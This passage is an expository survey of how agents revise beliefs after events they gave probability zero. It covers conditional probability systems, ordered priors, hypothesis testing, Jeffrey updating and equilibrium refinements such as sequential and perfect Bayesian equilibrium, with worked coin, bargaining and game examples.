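A conditional probability system gives every non-empty event E a distribution P(· | E), with P(E | E) = 1. Whenever G is part of F, F is part of E, and F is non-empty, the distributions must obey the product rule:

P(G | E) = P(G | F) × P(F | E).

If P(F | E) is positive, dividing by it gives the ordinary formula for conditional probability, with E as the background. If P(F | E) is zero, both sides are zero whatever P(G | F) is, so the beliefs held after E do not constrain those held after F.

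The product rule constrains how null events relate to each other. Suppose that after a refusal the buyer would give probability 2/3 to B (only p is true), 1/3 to C (only q is true) and 0 to D (neither is true). If it instead learns that p is false, only C and D remain. Given a refusal, the probability that p is false and the probability of C are both 1/3, so the product rule requires the buyer to be certain of C on learning that p is false.

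The buyer with slight doubts approached the same figures, 2/3 and 1/3, as its doubts shrank, with its doubt about q always twice its doubt about p. An agent can build a whole conditional probability system this way, by giving every world a positive probability, letting the small ones shrink to zero and keeping the limit of each conditional probability. But the limits depend on how the probabilities shrink. If the doubt about p is always the square of the doubt about q, B ends up with all the probability after a refusal.

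Statisticians face the same ambiguity with continuous quantities, where any exact value has probability zero. *A resolution of the Borel-Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (2025) gives a simple case. Two independent quantities each follow the standard normal distribution, and you learn that they are equal. What you should then believe about their common value x depends on which limit you use to define "equal". If you treat it as the limit of "differing by less than ε", the density of x is proportional to exp(−x²), which has a variance of 1/2. If you treat it as the limit of "having a ratio within ε of 1", the density is proportional to |x| exp(−x²), which has a variance of 1 and makes values near zero unlikely.

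*Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* (2026) concludes that to condition on an event of probability zero, a statistician must also specify the neighbourhoods that shrink to it. The maximum-entropy proposal gives a unique answer once you supply a distance between outcomes, so the choice of neighbourhoods becomes a choice of distance. Dalal's method has a similar difficulty, since it gives a unique answer only after someone has chosen the atoms.

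### An ordered list of priors

*Ordered Surprises and Conditional Probability Systems* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2022) describes a rule that is easier to picture. The agent keeps an ordered list of priors, μ₀, μ₁, μ₂ and so on, and every possible outcome has positive probability under at least one of them. When the agent learns E, it goes down the list to the first prior that gives E a positive probability and applies Bayes' rule to it.

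The paper's example is a coin toss. The coin can show heads or tails, land on one of two edges (one of which has worn thin), or come to rest on one of two marked spots. The agent's list has three priors, called here the face prior, the edge prior and the spot prior.

| Outcome | Face prior (μ₀) | Edge prior (μ₁) | Spot prior (μ₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
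| Thick edge | 0 | 7/8 | 0 |
| Worn edge | 0 | 1/8 | 0 |
| One marked spot | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| The other marked spot | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

Before the toss, the agent uses the face prior. If it learns that the coin did not land on a face, it switches to the edge prior and gives the thick edge a probability of 7/8 and the worn edge 1/8. If it learns instead that the coin landed neither on a face nor on the thick edge, it still uses the edge prior, because that prior gives this news a nonzero probability (1/8), and it becomes certain of the worn edge. It switches to the spot prior only if the news rules out both edges as well as both faces.

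Dominiak and colleagues prove that, for a finite set of outcomes, an updating rule is a conditional probability system if and only if some ordered list generates it. David Kreps and Robert Wilson had suggested one direction of this equivalence in their 1982 work on games.

A system can be converted to a list of priors. The first prior, μ₀, is the agent's initial distribution. The second, μ₁, is the system's distribution given the outcomes to which μ₀ gives probability zero. Each later prior is the system's distribution given the outcomes to which all earlier priors give probability zero, and the list ends when no outcomes are left. For any event E, let μₖ be the first prior that gives E positive probability. Every earlier prior gives E probability zero, so E lies within the outcomes that remained when μₖ was defined. The product rule then makes P(· | E) the Bayesian update of μₖ on E.

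To get from a list to a system, take G inside F inside E. If the agent uses the same prior μ for all three, then

μ(G)/μ(E) = μ(G)/μ(F) × μ(F)/μ(E),

which is the product rule. If it uses a later prior for F than for E, then F has probability zero given E, and so does G, which makes both sides zero. If it uses the same prior for E and F but a later one for G, then G has probability zero given either, and again both sides are zero.

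A second theorem in the paper derives the rule from an agent's choices. Its main condition, Conditional Consistency, applies to any event F that the agent considers possible after learning E. If two options differ only when F is true, the agent must rank them the same way after learning only E as after also learning F. Suppose that after a refusal the buyer would rather bet on B than on C, with its stake returned if D is true. If it then learns that D is false, it should still prefer the bet on B. This is reasonable because the buyer could foresee that news when it chose. But a buyer that prefers the bet on C can also meet the condition.

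### How the list corresponds to Grove's spheres

The support of a prior is the set of outcomes to which it gives positive probability. In the coin example, the three supports are the faces, the edges and the spots. The set of faces, the set of faces and edges, and the set of all six outcomes form a system of spheres. In general, you get the spheres by adding the supports one at a time in the order of the list. (If two supports overlap, an outcome belongs to the first one that contains it.)

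When the agent learns E, the first prior that gives E positive probability is the one whose support completes the smallest sphere overlapping E. After applying Bayes' rule to that prior, the agent gives positive probability to exactly the outcomes in the overlap. It is therefore certain of the same sentences it would believe under Grove's procedure, and its certainties satisfy all eight AGM postulates.

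Pacuit and colleagues prove this equivalence in both directions for a finite set of worlds. If you start from a system of spheres, you can spread probability evenly over the worlds that each sphere adds, and the resulting list produces the same beliefs.

A conditional probability system orders the levels as the spheres do, and also gives odds within each level. A buyer whose spheres rank B and C equally believes after the refusal that exactly one of p and q is false. If its second prior also gives B probability 2/3, the buyer can weigh the benefit of a higher offer against the risk that the seller is holding out. Any order of the levels and any odds would satisfy the product rule, so the buyer needs some other basis for choosing them.

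### Letting the priors compete

Ortoleva (2010), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, proposes a rule in which the news helps determine which prior the agent moves to. The motivating case is an investor who relies on an economic model. The investor updates the model's predictions by Bayes' rule after ordinary market news, but questions whether it was the right model after a financial crisis to which it gave a tiny probability.

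An agent that follows this hypothesis-testing rule has several priors, a threshold ε, and a second-order prior ρ, which assigns a probability to each prior. The agent starts with the prior that is most probable under ρ. When it observes an event E, it updates that prior by Bayes' rule if the prior gave E a probability above ε. Otherwise, it picks the prior π with the largest product ρ(π)π(E) and updates that one by Bayes' rule. If ε is zero, the agent chooses a new prior only when its starting prior gave E probability zero.

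Dominiak and colleagues apply the rule, with a threshold of zero, to the coin. The second-order prior assigns 1/2 to the face prior, 1/3 to the edge prior and 1/6 to the spot prior. The products are as follows.

| News | Edge prior | Spot prior | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a face | 1 × 1/3 = 1/3 | 1 × 1/6 = 1/6 | The coin is on an edge |
| Neither a face nor the thick edge | 1/8 × 1/3 = 1/24 | 1 × 1/6 = 1/6 | The coin is on a marked spot |

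The more detailed news favours the spot prior because 1/24 is less than 1/6. This breaks the product rule. Given "not a face", the worn edge has probability 1/8, but the product rule would make that probability 0, because it multiplies 1/8 by the probability of the worn edge given the detailed news, which is 0.

It also violates both supplementary AGM postulates. Let a be "the coin did not land on a face" and b be "the coin is not on the thick edge". After revising by a, the agent believes that the coin is on one of the edges. Since b is compatible with that belief, adding b yields the belief that the coin is on the worn edge. But if the agent revises by a and b together, it believes that the coin is on a marked spot. This violates Subexpansion, which requires the agent to keep the belief about the worn edge. It also violates Superexpansion, which allows only beliefs that the two-step procedure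 yields, and so rules out the belief about the marked spot. The six basic postulates still hold if the threshold is zero. With a positive threshold, Vacuity can fail too, because an investor may abandon a model after a crash that had a low but positive probability under that model.

Ordered surprises are a special case of hypothesis testing. To reproduce the ordered rule, ρ has to fall so steeply down the list that an earlier prior always scores higher than a later one, unless the earlier prior gave the news zero probability. For the coin, the construction in the proof gives the face, edge and spot priors probabilities of 64/81, 16/81 and 1/81. After the detailed news, the edge prior scores 2/81, which is higher than the spot prior's 1/81.

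### Is the rule at fault, or the postulates?

A good argument for abandoning the edge prior is that it gave the thick edge a probability of 7/8, and the coin was not there. Even if it had given the worn edge a probability of one in a million instead of one in eight, an agent following the ordered list would still conclude that the coin was on the worn edge, because one in a million is more than zero. That conclusion makes sense only if the agent considers the marked spots infinitely less plausible than the edges. If it considers them half as plausible, as under ρ here, a badly failed prediction should be able to make the marked spots more plausible than the edges.

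But an agent that takes ρ seriously should average the priors, weighting each by its probability, rather than pick one. Ortoleva acknowledges that a standard Bayesian would do this. For the coin, averaging gives 1/2 to the faces, 1/3 to the edges and 1/6 to the spots. On learning that the coin did not land on a face, the agent gives the edges 2/3 and the spots 1/3. When the thick edge is also ruled out, it gives the worn edge 1/5 and the spots 4/5. Like the hypothesis-testing agent, it changes its mind about which is more likely, but it was never certain of either. It also never encounters a null event, since it initially gave the coin a 1/2 probability of not landing on a face.

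So the hypothesis-testing agent breaks the postulates because it rounds a probability of 2/3 up to certainty, and later has to round in the opposite direction. If believing something means being certain of it and willing to stake any amount on it, the rule is at fault. A bookmaker who knows the rule can exploit the agent with a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to the agent but together guarantee it a loss. Once the coin has landed on neither face, the bookmaker buys two tickets from the agent. It pays one cent for a ticket worth $10 if the coin is on a marked spot, and 88 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is on the thick edge. The agent is willing to sell because it values the first ticket at nothing and the second at 87.5 cents. Someone then announces whether the coin is on the thick edge. If it is, the bookmaker collects $1 and is 11 cents ahead. If it isn't, the agent becomes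 certain that the coin is on a marked spot and buys the first ticket back for $9.99, which puts the bookmaker $9.10 ahead.

Weinstein (2012), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, partly defends agents that replace a model after it fails a test. Such an agent departs from Bayes' rule, but if it does so rarely, it is exposed only to small Dutch books. The losses on the coin are large relative to the stakes, but they can arise only after something happens that the agent thought impossible.

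If a belief is only a working assumption, the postulates are too strict. An agent may sensibly work with the model that currently looks best and switch when another overtakes it. Goodman and Salow reached a similar conclusion about beliefs that rest on high probability. Ortoleva presents the rule as a form of bounded rationality and gives reasons an agent might use one model at a time. For instance, estimating a model takes effort, and an agent that considers many complex models may fit them too closely to past data and predict worse. The buyer can therefore act on "the cost is not 50" after a refusal without treating the claim as settled.

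Hypothesis testing has a coherence condition, Dynamic Coherence, which is weaker than the product rule. Suppose that learning E₁ would make an agent certain of E₂, learning E₂ would make it certain of E₃, and learning E₃ would make it certain of E₁. Dynamic Coherence requires the agent to have the same preferences, and hence the same beliefs, after learning any of the three. The same applies to longer loops. Ortoleva proves that an agent that maximises expected utility and accepts its information follows a hypothesis-testing rule exactly when it satisfies this condition. The proof requires ρ always to select a single prior. If ties were allowed, a ρ spread evenly over all possible priors would fit any pattern of beliefs.

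### Using every prior at once, or the nearest belief

Lexicographic probabilities, which Lawrence Blume, Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel introduced in 1991, also come as an ordered list of priors, but the agent uses the whole list from the start. It compares two options by their expected value under the first prior, and if they tie, it goes on to the next. Suppose someone offers the buyer free insurance against a refusal. A buyer with ordered surprises is certain that the seller will accept, so it is indifferent to the insurance. A lexicographic buyer takes it, because it has positive expected value under a later prior. Neither buyer would pay a cent for it, since paying would be a loss under the first prior.

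The two approaches are mathematically close. In *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, Halpern reports Peter Hammond's result that conditional probability systems are equivalent to a subclass of lexicographic probability systems when there are finitely many states and the agent can condition on any non-empty event. But the two approaches lead to different choices, as the insurance example shows.

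Another approach comes from *Inertial Updating* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2023), in which the agent considers all the probability distributions that give the news probability 1 and chooses the one closest to its prior. This resembles the principle of minimal change that earlier theorists looked for in AGM, but the measure of distance is subjective, and the result depends heavily on which measure is used.

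If the agent uses ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance, it shares the probability of any ruled-out worlds equally among the remaining ones. The buyer that was certain of A therefore gives B, C and D a probability of 1/3 each after the refusal, so q is false with probability 2/3. If it had split D into two worlds according to the seller's motive, each of the four worlds would get 1/4, and the probability that q is false would rise to 3/4. Straight-line distance also disagrees with Bayes' rule when the news is unsurprising. An agent with prior probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05 that learns the first possibility is false ends up with 0.65 and 0.35 for the other two, whereas Bayes' rule gives 0.875 and 0.125.

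Other distances reproduce Bayes' rule for events of positive probability, and they can be extended to reproduce any conditional probability system. Dominiak and colleagues prove that inertial updating and hypothesis testing can explain exactly the same behaviour. An agent that satisfies Dynamic Coherence therefore always moves to the nearest belief by some measure of distance, even if the revision looks drastic to others. Telling an agent to change its beliefs as little as possible thus requires only coherence, unless one also specifies how to measure the change.

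### Never assigning zero

Much of this machinery would be unnecessary if the agent never assigned probability zero to a possibility. But ordinary conditioning creates permanent zeros whenever the agent learns something, as it did in the case of the forged invoice. Hansson (2023), in *A Basis for AGM Revision in Bayesian Probability Revision*, calls this the accumulation problem.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's answer was that evidence should not become certain either. Suppose an observation changes an agent's credence in E to some value x below 1. If the observation bears on other matters only through E, then Jeffrey updating sets the new credence in any proposition G to

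x × P(G | E) + (1 − x) × P(G | not-E).

With x = 1, this is ordinary conditioning. If the invoice raises the buyer's credence in a cost of 50 only to 0.99, the other 0.01 stays divided among the other costs in the same proportions as before. The buyer can then raise those credences again when it discovers that the invoice was forged.

Demski's *Radical Probabilism* presents Jeffrey's case as a dialogue. Someone sees a cloth in dim light and becomes 80 per cent confident that it is red. Jeffrey's opponent says that this person must be certain of some observation that justifies the 80 per cent. Jeffrey asks which one. That they were looking at cloth is only very probable, and they have no detailed knowledge of the light that struck their retinas. The retina processes its signals before sending them on, the optic nerve adds noise, and the brain processes the result again, so no stage gives the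 person an observation they can be certain of.

The opponent answers that nobody would design an artificial intelligence to have uncertain observations. A software buyer can treat only the arrival of a message as its evidence and remain unsure whether the seller sent it. The two approaches then give much the same results. Jeffrey's works better when the agent can't describe what it observed, or when its records may be corrupt.

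The result of Jeffrey updating can depend on the order of the evidence, a flaw that Jeffrey recognised. In Demski's example, two propositions X and Y each have a credence of 50 per cent. They are both true with probability 0.3, both false with probability 0.3, and each is true without the other with probability 0.2. An agent that first raises Y to 60 per cent and then X to 60 per cent ends up with Y at 61.5 per cent. If it raises X first, it ends up with X at 61.5 per cent and Y at 60. Jeffrey and the computer scientist Judea Pearl preferred to record how strongly each observation favours a proposition, for instance by odds of 3 to 2, and to multiply the existing odds by that ratio. Both propositions then reach 61.9 per cent in either order. This is also the more natural way to combine two reports from independent sources.

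No form of Jeffrey updating can raise a credence from zero, so the agent still needs to start with positive credences. Jeffrey recommended reserving probability 1 for logical truths. Hansson objects that people take for granted many things that might turn out to be false, and that this makes reasoning much easier. A buyer that had to account for a small doubt about every fact in every calculation would get little done.

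Hansson's own model keeps such beliefs and lets the agent retract them. It uses infinitesimals, and the agent fully believes anything whose probability is 1 or only infinitesimally less. When the agent learns a, it applies Jeffrey's formula and leaves an infinitesimal probability δ for not-a. Suppose the buyer gives B, C and D probabilities of 2ε, ε and 2ε², where ε is an infinitesimal, so it fully believes p and q. After the refusal, B has a probability of about 2/3, C has about 1/3, and D is still infinitesimal, so the buyer fully believes that exactly one of p and q is false. World A keeps probability δ, so the buyer can return to A if it learns that the refusal was a hoax.

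Hansson proves that full beliefs in this model change exactly as AGM requires, provided that only contradictions have probability zero. The one exception is that the agent ignores a contradictory input instead of accepting it.

Hansson's model also gives the agent a complete new probability function after each revision. A conditional probability system determines what the buyer will believe after a refusal, but not which system it should use from then on. The standard way to update a lexicographic list is to delete every prior that gave the news probability zero, which also deletes the buyer's record of what it would believe if the opposite were true. In Hansson's model, the size of δ affects how the agent responds to later surprises. If δ is the nth power of ε, the powers of ε attached to the worlds change just as ranks do under Spohn's rule when the agent learns a with firmness n. The agent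 therefore still has to judge how strong its evidence is, and its initial infinitesimals still have to determine whether it doubts p or q more.

### When every hypothesis is wrong

Giving every hypothesis a positive credence doesn't help if the truth is not among them. A model is misspecified when none of its hypotheses describes the process that generates the data. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) suggests telling such an omission apart from a credence of zero by asking the agent "Have you considered that this might be so?" An agent that had never thought of the possibility may well change its mind, but one that had considered it and given it probability zero has no reason to, because the question contains no information.

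A misspecified model need not produce any null events. Demski describes an agent that is tossing a fair coin but has only two hypotheses, one on which the coin favours heads and one on which it favours tails to the same degree. Let the chances of heads be 2/3 and 1/3, and let each hypothesis start with a credence of 1/2. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the first hypothesis, and each tail halves them, so after any number of tosses the odds are

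2^(heads − tails) to 1.

With a fair coin, the difference between the numbers of heads and tails returns to zero infinitely often but also moves arbitrarily far from it. The agent therefore becomes nearly certain that the coin favours heads, later nearly certain that it favours tails, and so on without end. While nearly certain of either bias, it loses about 1.085 bits per toss on average on the logarithmic measure, compared with one bit for an agent that stayed undecided and predicted heads with probability 1/2.

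Adding the missing hypothesis that the coin is fair, or even a hypothesis for every possible bias, does not prevent the same problem with other sequences. Demski supposes that the coin lands heads 5 times in a row, then tails 25 times, then heads 125 times, with each run five times as long as the last. If an agent assumes independent tosses with some fixed bias, its beliefs will again swing back and forth forever. One can add a hypothesis for this pattern too, but somebody has to think of it. Sometimes the agent cannot hold the right hypothesis at all, as when one AIXI agent faces another.

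A test with a threshold can at least detect that something is wrong. Suppose the agent with two biased hypotheses tosses its coin 1,000 times and gets between 450 and 550 heads, as it almost always will with a fair coin. Each hypothesis gave that result a probability of less than one in a trillion. Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other, so it doesn't show that both have failed, but testing each one separately would. The agent must also choose what to test. The number of heads is a better choice than the exact sequence, because any exact sequence of 1,000 tosses is extremely improbable even if the coin is fair, so a test of the sequence would reject every hypothesis.

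After rejecting both hypotheses, the hypothesis-testing agent chooses its next prior from those to which ρ already gives some probability. If the fair coin is not among them, the agent can only replace one wrong bias with another. A different method of updating may still be useful. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2025), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, prove that some non-Bayesian rules can outperform Bayes' rule when the model is misspecified. With the fair coin, for example, an agent that responded less to each successive toss would avoid most of the swings and predict better.

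According to Demski, Jeffrey also held that an agent needs a fixed updating rule only if it can foresee how it will change its mind. The usual Dutch book argument for Bayes' rule assumes that the bookmaker knows the agent's rule in advance. An agent that has to think before it knows what to make of a surprise has no such rule to exploit. Its credence today must still equal the average of the credences it expects to have later, and its credences must eventually converge, which those of the agent with the two biased hypotheses fail to do. The condition on averages does not constrain the agent's response to a null event, because that event has no weight in the average. A conditional probability system, by contrast, requires the buyer to decide what it would believe after a refusal while it is still certain that the seller will accept.

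## Beliefs at points in a game that were not expected to be reached

In a game, what a player would believe after a surprise can determine whether the surprise happens. Suppose a seller gets a part from a supplier. Everyone expects the supplier to charge 50, but it could charge 70, and only the seller learns the price. The part is worth 100 to a buyer, who offers 60. If the seller refuses, the buyer can make one last offer, either 60 again or 80.

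The buyer believes p, that the seller accepts any offer above its cost, and q, that the cost is 50, so it doesn't expect the seller to refuse its offer of 60. If a refusal would lead the buyer to give up q, it would conclude that the seller's cost was 70 and offer 80. A seller with a cost of 50 that foresees this will refuse the first offer to earn 30 instead of 10, which makes p false. If a refusal would instead lead the buyer to give up p, it would conclude that the seller was holding out and repeat its offer of 60, so the seller would gain nothing by refusing.

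The buyer doesn't need to be certain that p is the false belief. Let r be the probability the buyer assigns, after a refusal, to the cost being 70. An offer of 80 earns the buyer 20 whatever the cost. An offer of 60 earns 40 if the cost is 50 and nothing if it is 70, for an average of 40(1 − r). The buyer will repeat its offer of 60 if r is below 1/2 and raise it to 80 if r is above 1/2. The sale at 60 therefore depends on what the buyer would believe after a refusal, even though there is no refusal if the sale goes through.

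### Assessments and sequential rationality

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only its own. The definition doesn't restrict what players plan to do at points the game never reaches, so it allows empty threats. For instance, Beth might threaten to go to court if Amy proposes to split their money 70 to 30. If Amy believes the threat and would do worse in court than with an even split, she offers the even split, and Beth never has to act. But if Beth cares only about money, she wouldn't go to court, because it would cost her $10,000.

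Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out this threat by requiring a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, a part of the game that begins at a single point and doesn't split any information set. Beth's decision begins a subgame because she knows exactly what Amy has offered. The buyer's last offer doesn't begin one, because the buyer can't tell whether the supplier charged 70 or the seller is holding out. Whether the buyer's planned offer is sensible depends on how probable it considers each possibility.

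David Kreps and Robert Wilson therefore described a solution to a game as an assessment, which consists of a strategy profile σ and a system of beliefs μ. The strategy profile gives the probability of each action at every information set, and the system of beliefs gives the probability of being at each point in an information set if that set is reached. So σ represents what players expect to happen from any point onwards, and μ represents what they would believe about the moves that led there.

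An assessment is sequentially rational if no player could do better at any of its information sets by switching strategy. A player's expected payoff at an information set is the sum, over the points h in it, of

μ(h) × (the player's expected payoff from h onwards if everyone follows σ).

Sequential rationality alone permits any belief at a point that play was not expected to reach, as long as the strategy is optimal given that belief. Weak sequential equilibrium also requires beliefs to follow Bayes' rule, but only at information sets that play reaches with positive probability. Because it adds no constraint on beliefs elsewhere, its strategies may not even form a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

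### Beliefs as limits of small mistakes

Kreps and Wilson's own requirement, called consistency, is based on the idea that players occasionally make mistakes. If every action has positive probability, play can reach every information set, and Bayes' rule gives a belief at each one. An assessment (σ, μ) is consistent if some sequence of these error-prone strategy profiles converges to σ and their Bayesian beliefs converge to μ. A sequential equilibrium is an assessment that is consistent and sequentially rational, and Kreps and Wilson proved that every finite game has at least one.

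Suppose the supplier charges 70 by mistake with probability x, and a seller with a cost of 50 refuses an offer of 60 by mistake with probability y. If both probabilities are small, r is close to x/(x + y). As with the shrinking doubts described earlier, the limit depends on how fast x and y shrink relative to each other. The limit can be any value from 0 to 1, so consistency doesn't restrict the buyer's belief.

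It does restrict beliefs that require more mistakes than necessary. In an exercise from Bonanno's textbook, two people in separate rooms each have a switch, and a light in a third room comes on only if both turn their switches on. If the light comes on, they get $100 each and a person in the third room gets $300. If it stays off, the third person guesses the position of each switch. If both guesses are right, everyone gets $200. If only one is right, the guesser gets $50, the person whose switch was guessed correctly gets $100, and the other gets nothing. If both are wrong, nobody gets anything.

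In one Nash equilibrium, the first two people turn their switches on, and the third plans to guess "both off" if the light stays off. Neither of the first two would gain by leaving a switch off, since that would also pay $100. But suppose they forget their switches independently, with small probabilities x and y. If the light is off, the probability that both forgot is

xy / (xy + x(1 − y) + y(1 − x)),

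which tends to zero as x and y do. The third person must therefore believe that exactly one switch is off. Guessing "both off" would then earn only $50, while naming the likelier culprit would earn at least $100 on average. This changes the incentives of the other two. If the third person would always blame the first, the first can leave the switch off and collect $200. Both will reliably turn their switches on only if the third person would blame each of them with probability 1/2.

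Kreps and Wilson also suggested a more intuitive way to think about consistency. Each player has a list of hypotheses about everyone's strategies, ordered from most to least likely, much like the ordered list of priors described earlier. If an observation refutes the first hypothesis, the player moves to the second, and so on.

Kreps and Garey Ramey later showed that this reading doesn't always fit the definition (recounted in Bonanno, 2010, *AGM-consistency and perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Part I*). Milchtaich (2023) retells their example in *Agnostic Sequential Rationality*. Chance decides whether three players move in the order 1, 2, 3 or 3, 2, 1, and none of them knows which. In every Nash equilibrium, players 1 and 3 quit whenever they get to move, so player 2 never has a turn. Player 2's equilibrium strategy makes sense only if player 2 would assign each order a probability of at least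 1/3 after getting a turn. To believe that, player 2 must suppose that players 1 and 3 both sometimes fail to quit. But one of them has yet to move, and under the equilibrium strategy this player will certainly quit. Any hypothesis that explains player 2's belief about the past therefore contradicts what player 2 expects next.

Without that reading, it is unclear why rational beliefs should be limits of this kind. Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein called the requirement "a rather opaque technical assumption". The requirement is also hard to apply, because proving an assessment inconsistent means ruling out every possible sequence of mistakes.

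### Bonanno's plausibility order

Bonanno replaces the sequences with a plausibility order on histories. A history is a list of the moves made so far, starting from the beginning of the game. Write ha for history h followed by action a. The order ranks all histories, with ties allowed, and must meet three conditions:

- PL1: ha is never more plausible than h.
- PL2: At every decision point h, at least one action preserves plausibility, meaning that ha is exactly as plausible as h. An action that preserves plausibility at one point in an information set does so at every point in it.
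- PL3: Every outcome of a chance move preserves plausibility.

An assessment (σ, μ) is AGM-consistent if some plausibility order fits it in two ways:

- P1: σ gives an action positive probability if and only if that action preserves plausibility.
- P2: μ gives a point positive probability if and only if no other point in its information set is more plausible.

P2 applies Grove's procedure to a game. The information set serves as the new information, and the player considers possible only the most plausible histories in that set.

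A three-player game from Bonanno's textbook shows how the conditions work. Player 1 chooses a, b or c, and c ends the game. After b, player 2 chooses d or e. Player 3 then chooses f or g without knowing whether the history is a, bd or be. The 2010 paper gives these payoffs:

| Moves | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a, f | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a, g | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| b, d, f | 0 | 1 | 0 |
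| b, d, g | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b, e, f | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b, e, g | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the players plan *c*, *d* and *f*. This is a Nash equilibrium, because player 1 would get nothing from *a* or *b*, and the other two never move. It is also subgame-perfect, since the only subgame is the whole game. But *f* is sensible for player 3 only if player 3 assigns the history *be* a probability of at least 1/2, because *g* is better after both *a* and *bd*.

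No plausibility order allows that belief. Player 2 plans to play d, so by P1, bd is as plausible as b. Player 2 does not plan to play e, so be is less plausible than b and therefore than bd. By P2, player 3 must then assign probability zero to be.

Now suppose the players plan a, d and g, and player 3 is certain that the history is a. This order supports the assessment:

| Level | Histories |
|---|---|
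| Most plausible | the start of the game, a, ag |
| Second | b, bd, bdg, c |
| Third | be, beg, af, bdf |
| Least plausible | bef |

Taking one of the planned actions a, d and g leaves a history at the same plausibility level, and taking any other action lowers it, as P1 requires. Of the three histories that player 3 can't tell apart, a is the most plausible, as P2 requires. The plans are also sequentially rational, because player 1 gets 2, the highest payoff available, player 3 prefers g after a, and player 2 would get nothing from either d or e.

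With these payoffs, player 1 cannot choose c in any assessment that is sequentially rational and AGM-consistent. Choosing c is rational only if player 3 would play f with probability at least one half. But then player 2 would strictly prefer d to e, so be would be less plausible than bd, and player 3 would have no reason to play f. Restricting what player 3 may believe at a point that play never reaches therefore raises player 1's payoff from 1 to 2.

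AGM-consistency does not depend on payoffs. The textbook shows that an order can support c on the same tree if players 2 and 3 each choose by tossing a fair coin and player 3 assigns probability 1/2 to each of bd and be. Because e now has positive probability, it preserves plausibility, so be is as plausible as bd. With the payoffs above, however, player 2 wouldn't toss a coin, because d would earn 1/2 on average and e would earn nothing. The assessment is therefore not sequentially rational, even though an order supports it.

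### Perfect Bayesian equilibrium

A plausibility order determines which points have positive probability but not what those probabilities are. Bonanno therefore adds a condition for each level of the order that contains a decision point to which μ gives positive probability. There must be a single probability distribution over all such points on that level, and conditioning it on an information set must give the beliefs in μ. If one of these points leads to another, the later point's probability must equal the earlier point's probability multiplied by the probabilities of the actions in between. A player may thus choose new beliefs freely after a surprise but must then follow Bayes' rule until the next surprise.

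A perfect Bayesian equilibrium is an assessment that meets this condition, is AGM-consistent, and is sequentially rational. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole introduced the name in 1991 for a similar idea that covered a narrower class of games. One could build the same theory from a conditional probability system on histories, but that would require beliefs for every set of histories, even though a player can receive only a few pieces of information.

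The condition on probabilities can link the beliefs of different players. In another textbook example, everyone expects player 1 to end the game with c. If player 1 plays a instead, player 2 moves before player 3, and if player 1 plays b, player 3 moves before player 2. Neither player 2 nor player 3 can tell which of them moved first. Suppose a and b are equally plausible. If player 2 then assigns probability 1/4 to a, player 3 must assign probability 3/4 to b. The two must agree on the odds, but any other shared odds would also satisfy the condition.

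Every sequential equilibrium is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in Bonanno's sense, and the strategies in every perfect Bayesian equilibrium form a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Neither converse holds. For example, the plan c, d, f above is subgame-perfect but belongs to no perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Because every finite game has a sequential equilibrium, every finite game also has a perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

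A perfect Bayesian equilibrium can fail to be sequential. In one game where this happens, player 1 again chooses a, b or c and is expected to end the game with c. After a or b, player 2 chooses d or e without knowing which of the two player 1 chose, and is expected to end the game with d. If player 2 plays e, player 3 moves, also without knowing player 1's choice. In the textbook's equilibrium, player 2 would be certain that player 1 had played a, but player 3 would be certain that player 1 had played b. An outside observer with these beliefs would switch from a to b on seeing player 2 play e, even though player 2 had no information about which of the two player 1 had chosen.

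The AGM postulates allow this reversal, but sequential equilibrium does not. If player 1 plays a and b by mistake with probabilities x and y, and player 2 plays e by mistake with probability z, then the probability that player 1 played a, given e, is xz/(xz + yz). The z cancels, leaving x/(x + y), the same probability as before e.

The reversal seems even less reasonable in a simpler case. Suppose someone deals a card face down, and it is black with probability 0.9 and red with probability 0.1. Player 1 makes an unexpected move without looking at the card. The conditions on a plausibility order allow player 2 to become certain that the card is red, while consistency requires the probability of red to stay at 0.1. Consistency is clearly right here, because player 1's move could not have depended on the colour.

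Assuming independence is less obviously justified when two people's deviations might have a common cause. If two suppliers both break their usual habits on the same day, a buyer may reasonably suspect a strike, and the second deviation is then evidence about the first. Bonanno notes that AGM-consistency allows such correlations, whereas Kreps and Wilson's definition builds in several kinds of independence. The right response to the coin reports also depended on whether the witnesses' errors were related.

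A lemma of Kreps and Wilson's helps to picture this independence. For any consistent assessment, one can give each action a whole-number weight, which is zero if σ gives the action positive probability and positive otherwise. A history's total weight is the sum of the weights of its actions, and a player gives positive probability only to the histories with the lowest total in an information set. The reversal is impossible because e adds the same weight to the histories a and b. Forgetting both switches always has a higher total weight than forgetting either one.

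Bonanno's *A characterization of sequential equilibrium in terms of AGM belief revision* proves that such numbers are also sufficient in games without chance moves. If a plausibility order can be represented by numbers so that each action adds the same amount at every point of its information set, then some consistent assessment gives positive probability to exactly the actions and points that the order selects. The textbook adds a matching condition on probabilities and recovers sequential equilibrium exactly, without using limits. The numbers behave like Spohn's ranks and raise the same question of where they come from.

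### What the derivation from AGM assumes

*Perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Part II* (Bonanno, 2011) derives the plausibility order from the AGM postulates, for games without chance moves. It treats each of a player's information sets, together with everything that could follow it, as a possible piece of news. After each piece of news, the player would consider a certain set of histories possible. These responses can be part of a revision policy that satisfies all eight postulates if and only if a single ranking of histories produces them all.

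A player who is surprised several times can keep using the same ranking and needs no rule for changing it. This is because players remember what they knew and did, so each piece of news is at least as specific as the last.

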